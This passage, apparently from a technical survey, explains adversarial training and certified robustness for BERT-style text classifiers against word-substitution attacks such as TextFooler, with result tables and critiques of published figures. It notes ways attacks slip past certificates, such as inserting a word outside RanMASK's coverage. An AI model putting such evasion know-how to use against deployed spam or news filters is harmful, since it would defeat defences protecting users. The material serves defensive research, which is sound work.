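The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the model fixed and searches for the permitted version with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these worst versions. The label $y$ never changes, so the formula assumes that it is still correct for every version in $S(x)$.

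Suppose a review has three permitted versions, the original with a loss of 0.1 and two altered versions with losses of 0.4 and 2.3. (A loss of 2.3 means the model gives the correct label a probability of 10%.) Ordinary training uses the original, whose loss is already low, so it barely changes the model. Adversarial training updates the model on the third version, which has the highest loss. That update might lower the third version's loss to 0.5 but raise the second's to 0.9, making the second version the worst case. The attack therefore has to run again whenever the model changes.

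If the worst-case loss on a text is low enough, no permitted change can flip the label. A low loss under attack guarantees this only if the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that gradient attacks nearly do so for images. They ran one from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were very close together. A text attack searches far less thoroughly, so the loss it finds may be well below the maximum. Training on its results fixes the errors that this attack can find but may leave others.

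### The cycle of attack and retraining

In practice, developers approximate the min-max objective with a loop:

1. Fine-tune the model on the original texts.
2. Attack the current model on training texts.
3. Add the altered texts that fooled it to the training data, with their original labels.
4. Train on the enlarged set.
5. Return to step 2, discard the old altered texts, and attack the updated model.

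Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use a version of this loop in a method called A2T (Attacking to Training). It minimises the average of

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)$$

where $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text that the attack produces against the current parameters. They set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the original and altered texts equal weight. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs.

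In the universal trigger experiment described earlier, Arockiaraj and colleagues got their best result without that term, leaving the original texts out of training.

An alternative that takes less computation is to attack a fixed model once, add the resulting examples to the training data, and train a new model on the combined set. This is a simple form of adversarial data augmentation. The examples go out of date, however, because they come from the old model's failures, and the next attacker will search for the new model's failures.

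Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool an ordinary BERT, and gave them to a BERT trained with A2T, which labelled 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it still succeeded on 66% of reviews.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, compared the two procedures on AG News. They trained one BERT model on the original texts plus one altered version of each, generated in advance. They trained another using an attack that generated new altered texts for each batch (the small group of texts used for one update). The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

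| Attack used in the test | No defence | Examples generated once | Examples generated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry Attack | 86.2% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 87.6% | 59.4% | 25.1% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| BAE | 17.9% | 16.5% | 10.7% |

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the benefit of attacking the current model. Adversarial training ran for three epochs (passes through the data), so the second model could train on up to three altered versions of each text, while the first had only one. A fairer comparison would generate three versions of each text in advance. Still, the gap is large, and it appears under attacks that weren't used in training.

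The gains were also much smaller on long texts. On IMDB, generating adversarial examples during training lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 99.0% to 75.3%. Clean accuracy was 92.0%, so accuracy under attack was about 23%, compared with 71% on AG News.

### The cost of running a text attack inside training

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. TextFooler takes hundreds of forward passes for a single news item and also runs a sentence encoder. Meng and colleagues timed it at 2.48 seconds per AG News item. At that speed, attacking all 120,000 training texts once would take about 83 hours, and the attack would have to start again after every epoch.

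They therefore used a faster method, the Geometry Attack, which takes 0.44 seconds per item and would need about 15 hours. It first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to BERT's summary vector for the text, which gives the direction to move the vector to raise the loss. It then picks the word with the largest gradient, uses BERT to generate replacements, and discards those whose counter-fitted embeddings are too different from the original word's. From the rest, it chooses the word that moves the summary vector furthest in that direction. The attack can process many texts in parallel, which makes it practical to run on every batch.

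A2T saves time in two main ways. It ranks words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass instead of a separate query for every word. It also replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder, which can take up 9 GB of GPU memory, with a version of DistilBERT that needs about a tenth as much. Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 reviews |
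|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 seconds |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds |

A2T is nearly three times as fast as TextFooler per review, but its advantage per successful example is smaller. Its constraints are strict, and it fooled the undefended BERT on only 42.9% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler. If these rates also hold for training reviews, a successful example takes about 14 seconds with A2T and 20 with TextFooler. A2T also limits changes of meaning more tightly, which matters when the altered text keeps its old label.

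To reduce computation further, Yoo and Qi attack only some of the training texts. They train for one epoch on the original data, then for three more with altered texts added, equal in number to 20% of the original data. Before each of those three epochs, they shuffle the data and attack one text after another until enough attacks succeed. When they tested shares from 0 to 100% on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model.

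As adversarial training makes the model harder to fool, the attack has to try more reviews to produce the same number of altered texts. For 20,000 training reviews, the target is 4,000 altered texts. At a success rate of 42.9%, the attack has to try about 9,300 reviews to reach that target. At the 12.7% rate that Yoo and Qi measured after training, attacking all 20,000 would produce only about 2,500.

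### What A2T training achieved

The next table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. PSO is the particle swarm attack mentioned earlier.

| Attack used in the test | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
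| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T also defends a model against other word-substitution attacks, which is clearly true on IMDB. On the other datasets, many of the gains are only one or two points, which is within chance variation for 1,000 test texts. On Yelp, TextFooler did slightly better against the A2T-trained model than against the normally trained one. A2T permits fewer changes than TextFooler, so the model never trains on most of the texts TextFooler can produce.

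Some of the improvement doesn't require an attack. As a control, Yoo and Qi added similar numbers of new texts made by ordinary augmentation, either by translating texts into German and back or by generating variations with a language model (SSMBA). SSMBA alone lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 29.5%. It made no difference on Rotten Tomatoes, so ordinary extra data can't account for the gain from adversarial training there.

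An attack can also help train a model before it has seen any labels, which is appealing because unlabelled text is plentiful. Meng and colleagues first trained BERT to give each text and its altered version similar vectors, and different texts dissimilar ones. The altered versions came from an attack that replaced words to push the two vectors apart. After ordinary fine-tuning, TextFooler's success rate on AG News was 80.7%, compared with 87.6% without the extra stage. With adversarial examples generated during fine-tuning, the extra stage lowered the rate only from 25.1% to 23.5%.

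### Does a single round of augmentation help?

Researchers disagree about whether the version that needs less computation, adding adversarial examples generated once from a fixed model, helps. In what they called a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues collected the altered texts with which TextFooler had fooled BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI training sets, added them to the original data and trained BERT again. Accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on Rotten Tomatoes.

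Morris and colleagues repeated the test on Rotten Tomatoes with more care. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and its stricter version, TFAdjusted, produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the original data and fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs, with five random seeds for each training set. The seed determines, for example, the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the texts. They then attacked the models with both methods on 1,000 test reviews and found no significant change in robustness.

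They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each training set and happened to get a more robust one the second time. Their own results make this plausible, because robustness varied considerably between seeds and even between epochs of the same run. But this is a guess, and they tested it on only one of the two datasets.

The choice of test texts can't explain the original gain of 7.2 points, from 11.5% to 18.7%, because the standard error of the difference is only about 1.6 points with 1,000 texts. Differences between training runs could be that large, but the retrained model would then have had to benefit by chance on both Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI. The two groups' procedures also differed. For example, TextAttack's version of TextFooler accepts less similar synonyms than the original.

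Results on AG News suggest that the dataset matters. There, Li and colleagues found that adversarial data augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under a TextFooler attack from 19.1% to 38.6%. Meng and colleagues also found a large gain from training on examples generated once, as did Hauser and colleagues when they trained on TextFooler's output. On Rotten Tomatoes, even A2T's repeated attacks during training barely changed TextFooler's success rate. This may be because AG News has over twelve times as many training texts, so one round of attacks covers many more words and contexts. None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying only the size of the training set.

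The disputed effect on Rotten Tomatoes is also modest. If clean accuracy stayed at 86%, the gain that Jin and colleagues reported means TextFooler's success rate fell from 87% to 78%. Most attacks on the retrained model still succeed, whichever group is right.

Poor-quality examples might also have held back the models that Morris and colleagues trained. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. But there were nine times as many TextFooler examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. Training a model on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have helped separate the two.

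### Changing vectors instead of words

Embedding-space adversarial training doesn't require a search for replacement words. The developer takes the embeddings of the original text, a table of numbers $X$, and adds a small perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss. The gradient gives a direction for all the embeddings at once, so the developer doesn't need to query the model with candidate words or run a sentence encoder.

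The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used on images. The name comes from its use in minimising functions, but here it climbs towards a higher loss. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapt it to text with the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, $\|\cdot\|$ is length, and $\alpha$ is now the step size. $\Pi$ is the projection: if the perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, it shrinks it to that length without changing its direction.

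In a simple example, an embedding has only two numbers and the perturbation starts at zero. If the gradient is (3, 4), dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A step size of 0.1 makes the perturbation (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. If the norm limit is 0.05, the projection halves both numbers to (0.03, 0.04). If the next gradient is (4, −3), the step moves the perturbation to (0.11, −0.02), and the projection shrinks it to about (0.049, −0.009), which has length 0.05 again but a different direction.

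(Mądry and colleagues used only the sign of each gradient entry, so their first step would have been (0.1, 0.1). Their limit also applied to each pixel separately, while Zhu and colleagues set one limit for the whole text.)

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so with $K$ steps the search alone takes $K$ times as many passes as ordinary training. A backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute the gradients for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Standard PGD training discards these parameter gradients and trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", starts from a small random perturbation, averages the parameter gradients over all $K$ steps, and then updates the model once. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large that contains each text under $K$ different perturbations.

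Some models use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If different parts were off at each step of FreeLB, every step would attack a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps.

FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. On GLUE, the collection of language tests from which AdvGLUE takes its tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Li and colleagues later found that a variant with a larger search region also resists word swaps well.

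### Why a perturbed vector may match no word

A step along the gradient almost never lands on the embedding of a real word. For example, adding (0.03, 0.04) to the embedding of "film" gives a vector that no typed text could produce.

Zhu and colleagues' attacker can make changes that are impossible in words, which they argue makes it strictly stronger than one who can only edit text. But the norm limit also rules out some word swaps. Suppose that "film" lies at (0, 0), "movie" at (0.3, 0.1) and "flop" at (−0.2, 0.2). With a limit of 0.05, the perturbation never gets near "movie", so training never covers the swap that a real attacker would try. A limit of 0.32 reaches "movie" but also "flop", which can reverse a review's sentiment. Because "flop" is closer to "film" than "movie" is, any limit that reaches "movie" also reaches "flop".

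Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace the ball around each word with its convex hull, which is the set of all mixtures of the word and its synonyms. For a word whose $T$ options (including itself) have embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_T$, a point in the hull is

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

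If "movie" is the only synonym of "film" in the example above, the hull is the line segment between the two words. Equal weights give its midpoint, (0.15, 0.05), and no choice of weights gives "flop".

Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) uses gradients to find the most damaging combination weights. It computes these weights by applying a softmax to unrestricted numbers, so they are always positive and sum to one without projection.

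Most mixtures still match no real word. ASCC brings them closer to real words by subtracting a penalty from the attack's score. The penalty is proportional to the entropy $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$, which is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. In one test, the penalty raised accuracy under a PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. This suggests that a model learns more from perturbations that resemble actual substitutions.

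*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents DNE, which also mixes synonyms but begins with random weights. DNE draws these weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to one. One setting controls whether a typical draw puts nearly all the weight on one word or spreads it evenly. DNE then takes several gradient steps towards more harmful weights and trains on every mixture along the way.

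At prediction time, DNE draws new random mixtures for the text it receives (16 in the main experiments) and combines the model's predictions. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", DNE mixes the synonyms of "movie", some of which may not be synonyms of "film". DNE therefore also includes synonyms of synonyms during training, with less weight. On IMDB, removing this extension cut accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%. Removing the gradient steps instead cut it to 40.8%, while using one prediction rather than 16 cut it only to 66.0%.

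Both methods also update the embeddings of all the synonyms in a mixture together, whereas FreeLB updates only the embedding of the word in the text. Dong and colleagues initialized an otherwise ordinary LSTM with the word vectors from an ASCC model. Its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended LSTM.

There is less evidence for transformers. Dong and colleagues ran their main tests on older networks. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT on SNLI, where DNE raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%. Conventional adversarial training reached 58.2%, so DNE's advantage was only 3.4 points, compared with 45 points for an LSTM on IMDB.

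DNE also has an advantage that a real defender may lack, because it takes its synonym lists from the genetic attack, one of the two attacks used to test it. Li and colleagues object that defenders can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word, and many of them may lie outside a hull built from eight neighbours.

### The effect on clean accuracy

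Adversarial training can make image classifiers much less accurate on unmodified images. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on one standard image dataset and 15% on another. Text classifiers usually lose much less accuracy, and some become more accurate.

| Training method | Model and data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | BERT, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| A2T | BERT, SNLI | 90.3% | 90.2% |
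| A2T with words proposed by BERT | BERT, SNLI | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Geometry Attack on every batch | BERT, AG News | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Geometry Attack on every batch | BERT, Yelp | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| DNE | BERT, SNLI | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| DNE | LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 88.2% |

The third row comes from Yoo and Qi's A2T-MLM variant. It differs from A2T only in where it gets its replacement words, yet it lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that the replacements often change the text's meaning. For example, if the attack changes "good" to "bad" in a positive review's comment on a restaurant's food and the label stays the same, the classifier is trained to treat bad food as a sign of a positive review.

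Such errors can also distort robustness scores. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on ordinary text but more vulnerable to the A2T-MLM attack. Yoo and Qi suggest that when the attack changed a text's meaning, RoBERTa often gave the new text its correct label, which the test counted as a failure. BERT may have looked more robust partly because it kept the original label in such cases. Training a model to pass that test would reward it for ignoring words that affect the correct label.

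## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

All the results for adversarial training so far come from attacks, which try only a tiny share of the permitted versions of a text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word of a film review at most eight substitutes, but the median IMDB review still had $10^{31}$ possible versions, and the largest count was $10^{271}$. An attack of a million queries would test only one in $10^{25}$ versions of the median review.

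Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change the prediction. A proof for one text is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of texts that the classifier would label correctly under every permitted change, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

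A seemingly simpler method, giving all synonyms the same embedding so that swapping them changes nothing, can also merge words with opposite meanings, because near-synonyms form long chains. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

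### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every number in the network:

1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. Together these ranges form a box that contains all the permitted words.
2. Compute the range of each unit in the next layer from the ranges of its inputs, and repeat for every layer.
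3. Compare the ranges of the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct label is above the highest possible logit for every other label, the text has a certificate.

Suppose the first number in the embedding is 0.2 for "good", 0.5 for "fine" and 0.6 for "great", which gives the range [0.2, 0.6]. A unit in the next layer multiplies this number by −2 and adds 1. Because the weight is negative, the highest input gives the lowest output, −2 × 0.6 + 1 = −0.2, and the lowest input gives the highest output, −2 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.6, so the unit's range is [−0.2, 0.6]. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into [0, 0.6].

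For a unit with several inputs, weights $a$ and bias $b$, where the inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the range is

$$a \cdot \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

If the range for the correct label's logit is [0.8, 1.9] and the range for the other label's logit is [−0.4, 0.6], no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. If the other label's range is [−0.4, 1.0], the two ranges overlap and the proof fails, although the prediction may still be safe.

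The ranges in an ordinary network are usually too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues train the network to narrow them. They minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L + \kappa\,U$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $U$ is the highest loss that the ranges allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. Training starts with tiny boxes around the original words and gradually expands them to full size. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that each word and its substitutes fit tightly into a box. Without this step, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%.

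The table gives the results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Training method | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The abstract reports 75% accuracy under attack. The proved lower bound is almost as high, so a stronger search using the same substitutes could lower accuracy by less than a point. For the network trained with augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each review, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because they considered a search at every training step too slow.

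Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each epoch took two to four times as long. But computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

### Why transformers are harder

Jia and colleagues tested convolutional networks, LSTMs, networks that average word vectors and, on SNLI, a small attention model, but no large transformers.

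Interval bounds get looser with depth because they treat the units' values as independent. In the example above, one unit computes $-2x + 1$ from an input $x$ in [0.2, 0.6]. Suppose another computes $2x$, with a range of [0.4, 1.2]. Before any ReLU, their sum is always 1, but adding the two ranges gives [0.2, 1.8]. The next layer starts from this overly wide range and usually widens it further.

Attention adds to the problem because a transformer multiplies pairs of uncertain vectors to score how relevant each word is to every other, then applies a softmax to the scores. To find the highest possible weight for one word, interval bounds combine that word's highest score with the lowest scores of all the others. With two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each can receive a weight of up to 0.73. The real weights add up to 1, but the separate bounds allow a total of 1.46. BERT repeats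 these steps in twelve layers.

BERT's tokenizer is another obstacle. Interval bounds need one box per word, but it may split a word into two fragments and its synonym into three.

Robustness proofs exist for small transformers. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists one method, DeepT, but notes that it can't handle models with too many layers or layers that are too large, and rates its accuracy on large datasets as low.

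### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. The proof is about this vote and requires no analysis of the network's internal computations, so the classifier can be of any kind, including BERT.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a pool of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the pool changes too, but the old and new pools mostly overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap, as a share of the pool, that any permitted swap of word $i$ can leave. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

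$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The correct label is therefore safe if its lead over the runner-up is greater than $2q$, since the attack can lower the correct label's share by at most $q$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $q$.

For example, suppose swaps can change the pools of only two words in a text, and the overlaps are 95% and 90%. Then $q$ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. A vote of 80% to 20% could narrow to 65.5% to 34.5% at worst, so the label stays the same. A small group of synonyms shares a single pool, so swaps within the group don't affect the vote.

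Nobody can classify every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues estimate the shares from $n$ = 5,000 random copies and add a margin for sampling error. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels and an accepted error rate of $\delta$ = 1%, the certificate requires

$$\text{lead} - 2q > 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log|\mathcal{Y}|}{2n}}$$

For two labels, the right-hand side is about 0.046. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.60 − 0.29 = 0.31, well above that, so the prediction is certified. Unlike an interval bound, this certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

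SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. With a convolutional network it reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues had originally reported 74.2% for their method, and the two figures probably differ because Ye and colleagues used a different synonym table. Certified accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same changes to the text.

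Pool size involves a trade-off. With 20 words per pool, the convolutional network's clean accuracy was 88.5% but its certified accuracy was 65.6%. With 1,000 words, the copies lost so much of the original meaning that clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

### Voting over masked copies

SAFER's proof depends on knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy, using the mask token from BERT's pre-training. If most words are hidden, many copies will hide every word the attacker changed. Those copies are identical to masked copies of the original text, so the attack can't affect their votes, whatever the new words are.

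For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

Let $p$ be a lower limit on the correct label's share of the vote, estimated from 5,000 copies with 95% confidence. The certificate requires

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of correct votes, before the attack, among copies that show at least one attacked position. The attack can only remove votes that were correct before it.

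When 90% of the words in a 40-word news item are masked, four remain visible. If an attacker changes five of the 40 words, $\Delta$ = 0.427. With $p$ = 0.90 and the worst-case $\beta$ = 1, $p - \beta\Delta$ is 0.473 and the proof fails. With $\beta$ = 0.90, it is 0.516 and the proof succeeds.

Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ approximately equal to $p$ after finding that the two were close for randomly chosen positions. But an attacker would choose the words that the classifier relies on most, and copies that show those words are probably correct more often than average. The certificates therefore depend on an estimate of $\beta$ that may be too low. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would make the proof sound, but it would certify slightly fewer changes.

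Using RoBERTa with 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues report certificates for five changed words on more than half of the AG News texts. The correct number may be four, because their procedure raises $d$ by one until the condition fails and then returns that $d$ instead of the last one that passed. The results at lower masking rates suggest that this error affected the published figures. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word stays visible in about 60% of copies, so even a unanimous vote gives only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, yet the reported median is one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reran RanMASK on AG News with 80% masking and found a median of two words, while Zeng and colleagues report three.

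Masking works less well for sentiment, which often depends on one or two words. On SST-2, increasing the masking rate from 30% to 80% raised the reported median from one word to two but lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 81.4%. At 90%, the model did no better than guessing.

A larger certificate can also be undesirable. RanMASK's proof covers any word replacement, including replacing "good" with "awful". If a one-sentence positive review is certified for two changed words, the classifier will probably still label it positive after a change that makes it negative.

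*MaskPure* and *RobustMask* build on the same idea. *MaskPure* (2024) fills in the masked words before classifying the copies, and reports a median of at most two words on AG News. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents rather than classify them.

Both SAFER and RanMASK need far more computation than an ordinary classifier. Roitman's rough figures for a small model are 10 to 70 milliseconds per answer, so classifying 5,000 copies one after another would take between 50 seconds and six minutes. Processing copies in parallel reduces the wait but not the computation. A deployed system could skip the certificate and just take the vote. Zeng and colleagues used only 100 copies per text to test the vote against attacks, but that still takes 100 times the computation of an ordinary classifier.

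### Insertions, deletions and reordering

RanMASK's certificates cover only replacements, so an attacker can escape them by inserting a single word. CERT-ED's certificates cover edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. CERT-ED deletes words at random instead of masking them, which also hides how long the original text was.

If each word has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of being deleted, the certificate covers the largest number of edits $r$ for which

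$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \geq 1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}$$

where $\mu_1$ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. With 90% deletion and a vote of 95% to 5%, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since $0.9^5$ = 0.59 and $0.9^6$ = 0.53, the certificate covers five edits. Even a unanimous vote would cover only six.

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa. Their datasets included spam and unreliable news, where people have a reason to attack the classifier.

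| Dataset | Average length (words) | Ordinary accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | Median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam result is the most encouraging because accuracy barely fell and the median reached the maximum for 90% deletion. But six edits are less than 3% of an average email in the set, and a spammer can easily change more.

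Text-CRS gives separate certificates for synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. It uses a different kind of noise for each operation, such as shuffling words to certify reordering and adding random numbers to the embeddings to certify insertion. Each certificate uses 100,000 noisy copies of the input and has a confidence of 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs and BERT.

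On IMDB, BERT's certified accuracy with the lowest level of noise was 90.8% for insertions and 89.6% for synonym swaps, compared with 86.4% for SAFER on synonym swaps. These percentages don't show how large a change the certificates cover, and Zhang and colleagues found that certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero once the change exceeds a certain size.

The paper's introduction also reports a 64% improvement over earlier methods. That figure depends on scoring SAFER zero on four of the five attacks, because SAFER can certify only synonym swaps. On the fifth, TextFooler, the averages were 88.0% and 86.5%.

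According to Huang and colleagues, if the guarantees of Text-CRS are converted to edit distance, they cover no edits to texts longer than two words. This is consistent with its formula for word order, which limits the total distance that words may move to $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two leading labels' shares of the vote and $\lambda$ is at most the length of the text, $n$. Inserting a word at the front moves each of the other $n - 1$ words back one place, and Text-CRS counts the new word as having moved $n - 1$ places. The total, $2(n - 1)$, exceeds the limit for any text longer than two words.

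A sharper proof might avoid this problem. If the method shuffles all the words completely at random, their original order can't affect the vote, so only the inserted word itself should matter.

### A bound without certificates

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduces growth bound matrices. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is a limit on how fast output $i$ can change with input $j$. If the inputs change by $\delta_j$, then

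$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

If the limits are 0.5 and 2 and the inputs change by 0.1 and 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.45. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its inputs.

The paper derives these matrices for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of network for long sequences. It gives none for a transformer's attention layers, and it uses BERT to supply embeddings to the other networks. For an LSTM, the matrix covers the step for a single word, so a certificate for a whole review would have to combine bounds from hundreds of steps.

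The inequality could in principle certify a prediction if the correct label's lead is larger than the most the logits can move, but the experiments report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The introduction of *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists 84.3% as certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds. In the results, 84.3% is an LSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, compared with 67.6% for interval bounds, so the figure was measured by testing and not proved.

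### Changes outside the assumed set

Ye and colleagues reason that if SAFER has a certified accuracy of 87.35%, its accuracy under attack must be at least as high. This is true only if the attacker keeps to SAFER's synonym table, because the proof covers only those swaps. TextFooler can use words outside the table, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports that it reduced SAFER's accuracy on IMDB to 9.5%.

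Every method has similar gaps:

| Method | Changes that a certificate can cover | A change outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Any combination of listed substitutes | A synonym missing from the list |
| SAFER | Any combination of synonyms from its table | A misspelling |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of up to a few words | One inserted word |
| CERT-ED | Up to a few insertions, deletions or replacements | An added paragraph |

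Making the set larger closes some of these gaps, but a certificate can still cover only a small number of changes. An attacker who uses a language model to paraphrase a whole email will usually change far more than six words, so none of the four kinds of certificate will cover the new version.

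## Which defences hold up when all face the same attacks?

For changes that no certificate covers, developers have to compare defences by attacking them. Published scores are a poor basis for comparison because most papers choose their own synonym lists and limits on the attacker. In 2021 Li and colleagues tested ten existing defences and FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB, under the same rules. They trained BERT with each defence and attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on AG News and IMDB.

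### The rules of the 2021 benchmark

Each attack had to obey four limits:

- The altered text needs a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. This should protect defenders from texts with a new meaning, although Hauser and colleagues found that such a check usually stops few attacks.
- The attack can try at most 50 substitutes per word. Li and colleagues raised this number until the accuracy of an undefended BERT almost stopped falling, so the limit costs the attacker little. Papers that allow only 8 or 12 substitutes are much easier on the defender.
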